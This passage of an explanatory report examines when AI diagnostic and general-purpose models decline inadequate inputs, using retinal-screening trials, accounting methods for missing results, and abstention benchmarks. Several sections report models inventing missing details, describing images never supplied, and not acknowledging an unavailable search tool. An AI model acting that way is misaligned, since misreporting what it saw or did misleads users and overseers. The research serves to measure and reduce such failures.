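| 10% | 13 | 0.415 |
| 15% | 19 | 0.408 |
| 20% | 26 | 0.401 |
| 25% | 32 | 0.404 |

(The first figure is higher than 0.354 because the controller also influenced the predictor's training.) The patient with the tenth-lowest score passes at a rejection rate of 5% and fails at 10%. Beyond 10%, the clinic turns away more patients without any improvement. Even below 10%, the table isn't enough to choose a threshold, because the right one depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Verily's camera takes its burst of pictures in under a fifth of a second, so some unnecessary retakes are acceptable. The same strictness would be harder to justify in the Thai clinics, where a rejection could mean a journey to another town.

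### Images that no reader can use

Some inputs are inadequate for every reader. MDedge, a medical news site, quotes a researcher who received "retinal" photographs from primary care clinics that showed an eyelid or the curtains. Nobody could diagnose retinopathy from those, or from a black frame or an empty file.

If an image would look the same whether or not the patient had the disease, it carries no information about the disease. Neither today's specialists nor future software could use it to tell whether the patient has the disease.

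The reply has limits. A photograph that looks black on a screen may still contain faint differences in brightness that software could amplify, so looking black to a person does not quite show that it is inadequate for every reader. A failed photograph can also be evidence of disease if patients with advanced disease are harder to photograph. And the eyelid photograph might be fine for assessing a droopy eyelid. Even in these extreme cases, whether an image is inadequate depends on the task, though there is no need to specify the reader.

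So the objection still allows that some images are inadequate for any reader, but fewer than the usual error message suggests. Most disputed photographs are somewhere between black and perfect. If a specialist can read one that a program can't, and a sharper photograph would also help the program, then the program declines partly because of the image and partly because of its own limits. "Poor image" gives only the first reason. "Too blurred for this program to check for retinopathy" would be more accurate, because it leaves open whether someone else could do it.

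Specifying which reader an image is inadequate for can change what the clinic does next. A nurse using Verily's camera should normally retake a photograph when the camera flags it. But if the patient can't sit still for another attempt, the flagged photograph is worth sending to an ophthalmologist, because ophthalmologists in the study by Silvestrini and colleagues could grade 60% of the photographs that the camera flagged for retaking.

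## Which patients are turned away, and how should they be counted?

The patients whom a program turns away tend to be older and to have cloudier eyes than other patients, and in some studies they are also poorer and less often White. A study's reported accuracy can therefore depend on whether the researchers included these patients and whether they counted a missing answer as an error or as a referral.

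### The patients IDx-DR rejected

In the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, the software never accepted the photographs of 33 participants who had a completed reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues report that 10 of the 33 (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, which they describe as comparable to the rate of about 24% among the 819 participants who received a result. They may be right, but 33 people are too few to establish this, since the true rate among similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%.

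The trial also compared the 819 with all 73 participants whose results the researchers could not analyse:

| Characteristic | 819 analysed | 73 not analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 30.9% | 47.9% |
| Cloudy lens, or lens that graders could not assess | 10.4% | 47.9% |
| Black | 28.2% | 46.6% |
| White | 63.9% | 46.6% |

A cloudy lens blurs any photograph of the retina behind it, so the gap in the second row is no surprise. The paper states that the two groups differed significantly in lens status but not in race. However, if we compare Black participants directly with everyone else, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The choice of test may explain the disagreement. The trial recorded nine racial categories, four of which had fewer than ten people, and a test across all nine is less sensitive to a gap in one of them. Still, a comparison chosen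 after seeing the table deserves some suspicion.

Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that the software turned away more Black patients. Of the 73 people left out of the analysis, 40 lacked a completed reference grading and 33 were excluded because of the software, but the table combines the two groups. Since 34 of the 73 were Black, anywhere from 0 to 33 of the software's 33 rejections could have been Black participants. The lens figures have the same problem, although the trial did find separately that people with cataracts needed more attempts. A separate column for the 33 would have answered both questions.

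Abràmoff and colleagues also found no significant effect of race on the program's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) or specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears), but they could test this only among the 819. A program that is equally accurate for every group when it answers can still answer some groups less often.

### Who has ungradable photographs?

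Larger studies confirm the pattern for age and cloudy eyes. In the review by Tran and colleagues, six studies reported that cataracts or other cloudiness made images worse, and two reported problems with small pupils. Both conditions become more common with age. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, a study of the national screening programme, 7.6% of people had an ungradable photograph and no result from a follow-up examination, and their mean age was 72.

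*UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* describes volunteers in a large British health study. Those with an ungradable photograph or cross-sectional scan of at least one eye were older, lived in more deprived areas, and were more likely to be male and non-White. They also had higher rates of every medical condition the researchers considered. These characteristics overlap, so the comparison doesn't show that ethnicity itself makes an eye harder to photograph. But a strict quality gate would probably give fewer answers to people who already have worse health.

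The evidence on whether rejected patients are more likely to have retinopathy is mixed. The Scottish study followed 3,567 people whose first photographs were ungradable to their next screening:

- 2,198 (61.6%) had no retinopathy.
- 356 (10.0%) had retinopathy.
- 1,013 (28.4%) had ungradable photographs again.

The share with retinopathy was therefore between 10% (if nobody in the last group had it) and 38% (if everybody did). Some of the 356 may also have developed the disease between the two screenings.

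*Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of a screening programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, used medical records to look up the diagnoses of 799 patients whose photographs were ungradable and who had an eye examination with drops within a year. It found the most advanced form of retinopathy in 2.6% and macular oedema in 2.9%, and the researchers concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common than in other patients. Milder disease might have been more common, since another 24% had a record of retinopathy with no severity given. These figures exclude patients who never came for the examination.

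The ungradable eyes in *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a study of a handheld camera, were also only slightly more likely to have retinopathy (about 24%, against 22% in the whole study). But of 412 eyes that a grader could not assess without drops, 285 had a cloudy lens, and a full examination identified 37 eyes that needed urgent cataract surgery. For these patients, the failed photograph was a sign of a treatable condition, and a clinic that kept retaking it would have delayed treatment.

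These studies suggest that a rejection is a poor reason to send somebody home, because sight-threatening retinopathy is at least about as common among rejected patients as among others, and other eye problems are probably more common. The studies don't suggest that rejected patients have far more sight-threatening retinopathy.

### When declining widens a gap between groups

A program that declines because of low confidence can also treat groups unequally, even if every image is sharp. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues describe their 2021 paper on this problem, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. One of their tasks was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It will then do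 badly on the patients who most need the diagnosis, those who have the fluid but no drain yet.

The researchers tested models on this task and four others: identifying hair colour in photographs, classifying birds by type, detecting toxic comments, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset contained a misleading clue like the drain. The researchers gradually raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy for each group separately.

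Average accuracy rose reliably on all five tasks, but accuracy for the worst-off group often did not. It fell on hair colour. On the X-rays, birds and comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and never gained more than 10 percentage points until the model was declining so many cases that the results became noisy. The researchers had chosen X-rays in which drains and fluid went together even more often than in the original collection, so the effect may be weaker in an ordinary hospital.

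Declining cases can lower a model's accuracy on those that remain. Suppose a model is right about 4 of 10 patients with untreated fluid and confidently wrong about the other 6 because their X-rays show no drain. If it declines the two cases it is least confident about, both of which it would have got right, its accuracy for this group falls from 40% to 25% (2 of 8). Jones, Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions of confidence, declining more cases raises a group's accuracy if the model was right about at least half of that group to begin with, and lowers it otherwise.

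Their most promising remedy was to train the model to minimise its error on the worst-off group instead of its average error. When groups started with equal accuracy, declining then helped them at roughly the same rate. But to train a model this way, developers have to know in advance which groups matter and label every training example with its group.

A hospital that looked only at who was turned away would miss this problem, because the patients with untreated fluid are harmed by a confident wrong answer. For patients with cataracts, the more likely harm is getting no answer. A fairness check therefore needs to measure each group's accuracy as well as its rejection rate.

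### Patients who disappear before the analysis

Rejected patients often drop out of a study before anyone calculates the program's accuracy. The Liberian study, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, started with 3,164 images, of which 26.7% were ungradable. The researchers then excluded people with eye conditions that prevented good photographs. Among the remaining 1,357 participants, about 17% of images were ungradable. The study also gives a rate of 5.8%, but that figure covers only the 2,396 images, two per person, from the 1,198 participants with at least one gradable eye. It leaves out the 159 people with no gradable eye. A health ministry that planned its services around 5.8% would greatly underestimate how many of its patients' images would be ungradable.

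Such exclusions can also make a program look more accurate. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,748 people with diabetes in rural China and excluded 104 eyes (3.0%) because of poor image quality. On the other 3,392 eyes, the program had a sensitivity of 90.6%, but among those with severe cloudiness, sensitivity was 81.0%. The program would probably have done at least as badly on the 104 worse photographs. Their small number limits the effect on the overall figure, but a clinic with many elderly patients may have to exclude far more than 3% of eyes.

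The size of the loss also depends on whether one counts patients or photographs. *Advancing healthcare with artificial intelligence*, a Brazilian study, had 55,371 photographs of 5,308 people and analysed 15,816 photographs of 4,590 people after a quality evaluation. It kept 86% of the patients but only 29% of the photographs.

### Recounting the IDx-DR trial

The usual results table for a test has two rows, for positive and negative results, and two columns, for people with and without the disease. A 3×2 table adds a row for tests that gave no answer. Abràmoff and colleagues published enough detail to construct one:

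| IDx-DR output | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Insufficient quality | 10 | 23 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |

The likelihood ratio of a rejection is about 1.3 (10/208 divided by 23/644), so in this trial a rejection was only weak evidence that the patient had retinopathy.

The 33 people in the middle row can still change the program's measured accuracy:

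| Treatment of the 33 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173/198 (87.4%) | 556/621 (89.5%) |
| Count them as errors | 173/208 (83.2%) | 556/644 (86.3%) |
| Count them as referrals | 183/208 (88.0%) | 556/644 (86.3%) |
| Count them as cleared | 173/208 (83.2%) | 579/644 (89.9%) |

(These are simple proportions. The trial's headline figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model, and the specificity includes a correction for the recruitment of extra higher-risk patients.)

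The program exceeds the trial's 85% sensitivity target if the 33 rejected patients count as referrals and misses it if they count as errors, although its answers are the same in both cases. Shinkins and colleagues sensibly suggest matching the analysis to how clinics will use the test. If a clinic sends every rejected patient to an eye specialist, the third row applies. The 10 people with disease see someone who can diagnose them, but 23 people who turn out not to need treatment are also referred. If the clinic tells rejected patients to come back next year, the last row is more accurate.

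Abràmoff and colleagues reported separately that 96.1% of participants received a result, which accounts for the 33 who did not. They ran a worst-case analysis for the 40 people without a reference grading, assuming that the program was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, and specificity was 89.8%. They did not run the same analysis for the 33, but anyone can do so from the published numbers, whereas many studies don't publish enough data to allow it.

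### Should a missing answer count as an error?

An intention-to-diagnose analysis counts every missing answer as an error, either a false negative if the patient has the disease or a false positive if they don't. The aim is to judge a test by everyone who was supposed to get a diagnosis from it.

Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey showed in 2012 how much this can matter for CT angiography, a scan of the heart's arteries. Schütz (2013) summarises the work in a dissertation, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26, with 2,298 patients, had enough data to calculate both kinds of table. Across the 26, pooled sensitivity was 98.2% without the unreadable scans and 92.7% with them. Including these scans also lowered the likelihood ratio of a positive result from 9.1 to 4.4, making a positive scan much weaker evidence of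 narrowed arteries.

The effect can be larger in patients who are hard to scan. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a 2025 study of candidates for a heart-valve procedure, doctors could not evaluate 78 of 285 arteries. Including these arteries lowered overall accuracy from 87% to 66%. Negative results remained 95% reliable for ruling out narrowing, though fewer patients had them. The unchanged reliability suggests that the researchers counted the unreadable arteries as positive.

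In *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) object to the intention-to-diagnose method and treat a missing answer as missing data. Suppose the unreadable scans, had they been readable, would have been right as often as the other scans, both among people with the disease and among people without it. Leaving them out then gives the correct sensitivity and specificity, and counting them as errors makes the test look worse than it is. In one set of simulations, where the true sensitivity was 70% and 10% of results were missing, the intention-to-diagnose estimate of sensitivity was too low by about an eighth. Ma and colleagues also reanalysed the 26 heart studies with their own method and estimated sensitivity at 98.0%.

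This dispute is partly about which question to ask. Ma and colleagues estimate how accurate the scan is when it works, whereas Schuetz and colleagues estimate how often it gives patients a correct diagnosis. A manufacturer comparing two scanners may want the first figure, but a hospital deciding whether to replace an existing test needs something closer to the second.

Whether the assumption about missing answers is true depends on the reason for declining. It is plausible if a technician accidentally deletes a scan. It is doubtful for a cloudy eye, since the Chinese study found lower sensitivity in eyes that were severely cloudy but still gradable. It is false for hard cases, because a program with a confidence threshold declines the cases it is most likely to get wrong, so the missing answers would have been worse than the rest. In the earlier example of ten photographs, the program was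 wrong about one of the seven it answered and would have been wrong about two of the three it declined. Leaving out low-confidence cases therefore makes the program look more accurate than it is, even when leaving out deleted scans does not.

### Counting the two reasons separately

Shinkins and colleagues give an example of a study that handled the two reasons differently. Blick and colleagues tested CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, for diagnosing bladder cancer. Five scans failed for technical reasons. The researchers found that these failures were unrelated to cancer, so they left the scans out and reported the causes. Another 111 scans worked but were inconclusive:

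| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Blick and colleagues wanted to know whether the scan could replace flexible cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the bladder through a thin tube. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a further examination with a rigid instrument, so the researchers counted them as positive. Counted this way, the scan had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 83%, and 58% of people with a positive result had cancer. If the inconclusive scans are left out, sensitivity is 94%, specificity is nearly 100%, and 99% of people with a positive result have cancer.

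Cancer was less common among patients with inconclusive scans (9%) than among all patients in the table (20%). Counting these scans as positive still makes sense because a 9% risk is too high to ignore. How to count a missing answer depends on what happens to the patient next, which often depends on why the answer is missing.

The timing of the count also matters because the number of inadequate inputs depends on how many attempts a clinic makes, as the retakes and eye drops in the IDx-DR trial showed. More attempts usually won't reduce the number of hard cases, because running the same model again on an adequate photograph doesn't make a hard case easier.

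Few studies report enough to make such distinctions. Shinkins and colleagues examined 22 reviews, published between 2005 and 2011, that had checked 1,156 studies of diagnostic tests against the STARD reporting guideline. Only 400 of the studies (35%) adequately reported whether they had inconclusive results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the requirement differently.

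Under the 2015 version of STARD, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results, meaning any result that is neither positive nor negative. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* also encourages them to report how often and why such results occurred, along with any failures to complete the test, but doesn't prescribe one method of analysis. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for clinical trials of AI systems, researchers should report how they assessed and handled input data that were missing or of poor quality. This covers inadequate inputs, but a trial could meet the requirement without counting the cases the model declined because they were hard.

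Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. An estimand is a precise description of the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. For a diagnostic test, their framework requires researchers to specify the patients, the disease, the test, the measure of accuracy and a strategy for each event that might interfere with the result. They illustrate the strategies with an invented study of CT scans for lung cancer, in which 64 of 200 patients cough during the scan:

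| Treatment of patients who cough | Name of the strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the scan anyway | Diagnostic policy | 70% | 90% |
| Study only patients who don't cough | Principal stratum | 75% | 92% |
| Count coughing as a positive result | Indicative event | 90% | 69% |
| Count coughing as a negative result | Indicative event | 30% | 94% |
| Count coughing as an error | Setback | 30% | 69% |

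Of two further strategies, one estimates what the scan would have shown without the cough, and the other uses only the part of the scan from before it. The range from 30% to 90% is so wide because more than half of the invented cancer patients cough. In the IDx-DR trial, where only 4% of patients had no result, the choice of strategy changed sensitivity by about 5 percentage points.

The framework's main contribution is to require researchers to choose and justify these strategies before the study begins, while allowing a different one for each event. Fierenz and colleagues suggest counting a scan as positive if the patient stops it because of shortness of breath, which may be a symptom of cancer. If the patient stops because of claustrophobia, which is unrelated to cancer, they suggest estimating the missing result from other information. A study of retinal screening could count a cloudy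 lens as a referral, repeat the photograph after a camera fault, and send a sharp but ambiguous photograph to a second reader.

To count patients by the reason they were turned away, researchers need software that reports the reason. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues compared eight commercial programs on about 200,000 visits to an English screening service in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025). The *Supplementary appendix* lists the outputs they requested from the manufacturers. It separates technical failures, such as a corrupted file, from invalid images, such as a picture of the front of the eye, and from retinal photographs that are too poor to grade. However, it combines ungradable images and technical failures in each patient's overall result.

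The main analysis then counted every unassessable image as a positive result, like suspected disease. This was reasonable for the study's purpose, because a human grader would look at all of these patients, but it makes the error rates harder to interpret. Among patients with no visible retinopathy, the share with a positive result ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% between programs, and for a single program it differed by up to 44 percentage points between patient groups. If a program has a high rate among people over 75 because it mistakes harmless features for disease, its developers need to retrain it, but if cataracts make the images unassessable, those patients need an examination that doesn't rely on a photograph.

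## Do language and vision models notice an inadequate input?

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, usually have no separate quality check on the input. If a user forgets to attach a scan or leaves out a dog's weight, the model that writes the answer must also detect the omission. Researchers test for this by mixing questions that contain enough information with questions that don't. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are appropriate. A model that declines every question has a recall of 100%, so recall is informative only alongside precision or accuracy.

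### Missing text

AbstentionBench, which includes the question about the dog's prednisone, combines 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to test 20 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several open models. The models did best on questions with no known answer, and recall was nearly perfect on one set of these. They did worse when a detail was missing, and recall fell close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. So a model that declines questions with no known answer may still invent a missing detail.

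Average recall barely changed with model size between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant improved recall for most kinds of unanswerable question. But in Tülu 3, a series of models released after each training stage, it lowered recall for questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples of such questions.

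Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can be worse than ordinary models at declining when they lack something they need. Abstention was an average of 24% lower in DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 than in the ordinary models from which their developers had built them. It was lower even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. When s1.1 had room for longer reasoning, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its recall on unanswerable ones stayed the same or fell. Results for o1 were mixed, so the effect may not apply to every reasoning model.

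Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is the reward in training. If a model earns a reward only for a correct final answer, and every training question has one, the model gains nothing by declining. An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall in both kinds of model without much loss of precision. (A small language model judged which responses counted as abstentions. It was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled, so small differences between models mean little.)

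Newer models don't necessarily ask for missing details more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 realistic health conversations. On one version of the test, GPT-5.4 scored 96.6%, up from 94.5% for GPT-5.2. But it asked for much less context, and OpenAI lists "poorer context-seeking when information may be missing" among the model's main weaknesses. The overall score still rose because of gains elsewhere, such as more precise answers when the user had already given enough context.

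### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model can recognise in its reasoning that information is missing and still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and abstention separately in two open reasoning models, using mathematics, science, history and medicine questions with missing information. Another language model read the reasoning to check whether it mentioned the missing information. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the problem in 45.3% of questions but abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the rates were 52.9% and 21.1%.

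The researchers tried three remedies:

- an instruction to check first whether all the necessary information is available
- reinforcement learning that rewards the model for abstaining when information is missing
- Judge-Then-Solve, which trains the model to write a verdict on whether the question is answerable before it attempts a solution, and to stop there if the verdict is no

Their detection and abstention rates divide the questions with missing information into three groups:

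| Model and remedy | Did not notice the gap | Noticed but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no remedy | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek, instruction | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek, reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen, no remedy | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen, instruction | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
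| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

(The text of the paper gives Qwen a higher detection rate after reinforcement learning than its main table does, 77.8% instead of 69.4%. That would put 14.2% in the "noticed but answered" column.)

Without a remedy, both models failed more often because they didn't detect the gap in the input than because they detected it and answered anyway. Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the second kind of failure, which is unsurprising, since it trains the model to stop as soon as it has written "unanswerable". Its effect on the first kind varied. The DeepSeek model detected far more gaps than before, but the Qwen model detected hardly any more than it did with a simple instruction.

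The reward in Judge-Then-Solve also distinguishes missing information from difficulty. If a question is complete, the model gains a point for a correct answer, gets nothing for a wrong one and loses a point for declining. This discourages the model from declining just because a question is hard. Declining should then be a clearer sign of an inadequate input, but the reward also encourages guessing on hard cases, which would be a poor policy for a medical system. After this training, the models still declined some complete questions, and the share of complete questions they answered correctly fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

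*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in five open reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families. The models were given unanswerable versions of mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. One is to evaluate [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)], with no definition of the operation ⊗. The prompt instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, but they did so on only 16.9% to 54.2% of the problems. In the other cases, they sometimes invented the missing detail and sometimes kept returning to the same doubt until they ran out of space.

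To test whether the models had internally registered that a problem was unanswerable, Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers could separate answerable from unanswerable problems with an accuracy above 80%. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and asked why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often explained correctly. This is weaker evidence, because the question already states that the problem has no answer. When the researchers monitored the internal activity for signs that a problem was unanswerable and prompted the model to abstain at the right moment, abstention rose to between 60.9% and 78.2%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

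Whether a model notices a gap also depends on how hard the problem is. Qwen3-14B abstained on 54.2% of the competition problems but on 82.3% of those in an easier collection. It solved 66.6% of the answerable problems in the first collection and 94.3% in the second. A reader can't easily tell that a condition is missing without some idea of how the solution would use it. A limited model may therefore overlook an inadequate input because the problem is also hard.

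### Retrieved documents

Many AI systems search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find together with the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A wrong answer can mean that the search failed to find the necessary facts or that the model misused them. *Sufficient Context* (2024) separates these errors by labelling the passages for each question as sufficient or insufficient to infer the answer. It then grades each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, which here means an incorrect answer. The six combinations have different explanations:

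| Response | Sufficient passages | Insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model probably used the passages | The model remembered the answer or guessed it |
| Abstention | The model failed to use adequate input | The model responded appropriately to inadequate input |
| Incorrect | The model misread the passages or reasoned badly | The model failed to notice or act on the gap |

A single accuracy figure would combine both entries in the top row, even though a correct guess from insufficient passages doesn't show that the model can use documents. A single abstention rate would combine both entries in the second row, so a developer who saw many abstentions could not tell whether to improve the search or replace the model.

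The method depends on accurate labels, which a language model can assign by reading the question and the passages. One labelling prompt printed in *Sufficient Context* swaps its two definitions, so "sufficient" means the documents are not sufficient. This is presumably a typing error, but anyone who copied the prompt could get reversed labels. The grading also groups empty responses with "I don't know", so a technical failure can be counted as a decision to abstain.

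OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. A response fails if the final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. This ratio doesn't show how often either model failed, since it would be the same for rates of 50% and 5% as for 1% and 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its own products use to prevent such misreporting, so users of those products should see fewer failures. A model that reports an unavailable search tool might still overlook a search that worked but returned the wrong documents.

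### Hidden objects

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it may have to notice that a picture doesn't show the subject of the question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, called SpatialUncertain, in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*. They generated 240 computer-simulated indoor scenes and chose a target object in each, such as a coffee table. They then placed another object between the camera and the target and left the rest of the scene unchanged.

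The simulator measures how much of the target remains visible by comparing the same view with and without the obstruction. If the target covers 2,000 pixels without the obstruction and 60 with it, 3% is visible. Zhang and colleagues class anything below 5% as fully hidden. If the question is whether such a target is visible, a model can still correctly answer that it isn't. If the question is about its size, its distance or its position relative to another object, the correct response is "cannot determine". For partly hidden targets, the researchers kept only questions that human reviewers could answer reliably from the picture.

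They tested eight models on these questions, of which 22% were unanswerable:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall of abstention | Precision of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% | 45.3% |
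| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% | 50.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% | 54.0% |

No model exceeded 55% on both recall and precision, although Gemini 3.0 Flash came close. All eight exceeded the 22% precision expected from declining at random. GPT-4o declined the most questions about hidden objects, but more than half of the questions it declined were answerable. GPT-5-mini rarely declined an answerable question, but it gave a definite answer to more than 90% of questions about hidden objects.

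The models generally did well when asked directly whether the target was visible, so much of the problem was that they didn't use this information when answering the other questions. The reasoning models similarly noticed a missing condition and answered anyway. Prompting GPT-5-mini to check the evidence first raised its recall from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Further training was more effective, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's recall from 69.3% to 94.7% and its accuracy on answerable questions from 53.1% to 74.6% on scenes it hadn't been trained on. Those scenes came from the same simulator as the training scenes, so the improvement may be smaller in real rooms.

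In a second part of the test, both objects are visible but the view is misleading. For example, the camera is much closer to the smaller of two chairs, so that chair looks larger. The models usually judged by appearance and seldom declined. A careful viewer can sometimes work out the true sizes from the perspective, so declining isn't the only good response here. The same mistake occurred with photographs of real rooms. When the viewpoint changed, GPT-5-mini contradicted itself about which object was larger on 30 of 35 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 23.

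Zhang and colleagues also applied a version of the better-input test to these misleading views. With the original picture alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the true sizes correctly about 25% of the time. A map of the distances in the same picture raised this to 33%, but a second picture from a better angle raised it to 51%. The models had trouble recognising when they needed that second picture. When asked to choose the most useful of five views, GPT-5.4 succeeded 70.9% of the time. Its success rate was 28.5% when it first had to either answer correctly or decline, and could choose a view only after declining.

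### Gaps in videos

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests whether models notice that a video lacks the evidence for an answer. It has 1,404 matched pairs of simulated physics questions. In some pairs, one video shows a collision and the other hides it behind a wall. In others, one video shows how tumbling dice land and the other stops too early for anyone to predict the result. The remaining pairs use a complete video but change the question, for instance by referring to a ball of a colour that isn't in the video.

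The main score is

accuracy × (abstention recall − false abstention rate),

with a minimum of 0. Accuracy and false abstention come from the answerable half of each pair, and recall comes from the unanswerable half. A model with an accuracy of 60%, a recall of 50% and a false abstention rate of 10% would score 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.24. A model that always or never abstains scores 0.

Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models or settings: six from Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, five from GPT-5, three from Qwen3-VL, and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, 0.292, when the prompt didn't mention abstention. Most models were much better at noticing a faulty question than a missing part of the video. These are the recall figures for four of them:

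| Model | Wall hides the outcome | Question asks for an unobservable detail | Video stops too early | Question has a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 16.6% | 24.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 17.0% | 6.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 23.7% | 28.6% | 0.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 14.1% | 33.8% | 12.9% | 82.3% |

The difference is largest in the last two columns. A model can often reject a false premise from the wording alone, but it has to follow the video to notice that the dice are still moving when the video ends. The GPT-5 models received separate frames instead of a video, which makes comparisons with the other model families less certain.

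Telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised the best score to 0.568, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget. False abstention stayed at about 5% or less for most models but reached 25.6% for Gemma. So the models already had much of the ability to notice gaps but weren't using it. Classifiers trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activity support this, since they could tell answerable from unanswerable videos even in types of physics scene they had not trained on. Longer reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash but made the larger Qwen3-VL model less likely to abstain, so the harm that Kirichenko and colleagues found from reasoning training is not universal.

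For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to watch videos from a household robot's point of view and write 500 questions for it. Of these, 32.4% needed information that the robot didn't have. The researchers then built a larger test, in which people identified 91.2% of the unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, identified 42.8%, GPT-5 identified 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified only 1.0%.

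The rates behind these averages vary widely by kind of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 86.3% of questions about unavailable information, such as who put a vase on the table before the video began. It abstained on only 4.4% of questions with an unclear reference, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with several white cabinets. As in the physics videos, the wording of the first question is a strong clue that the input is inadequate, while the problem with the second is clear only to someone who has checked how many white cabinets there are.

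### No image at all

Models often describe images they were never given, even though a missing image should be the easiest inadequate input to notice. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these with questions about images in 20 categories, without attaching any image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

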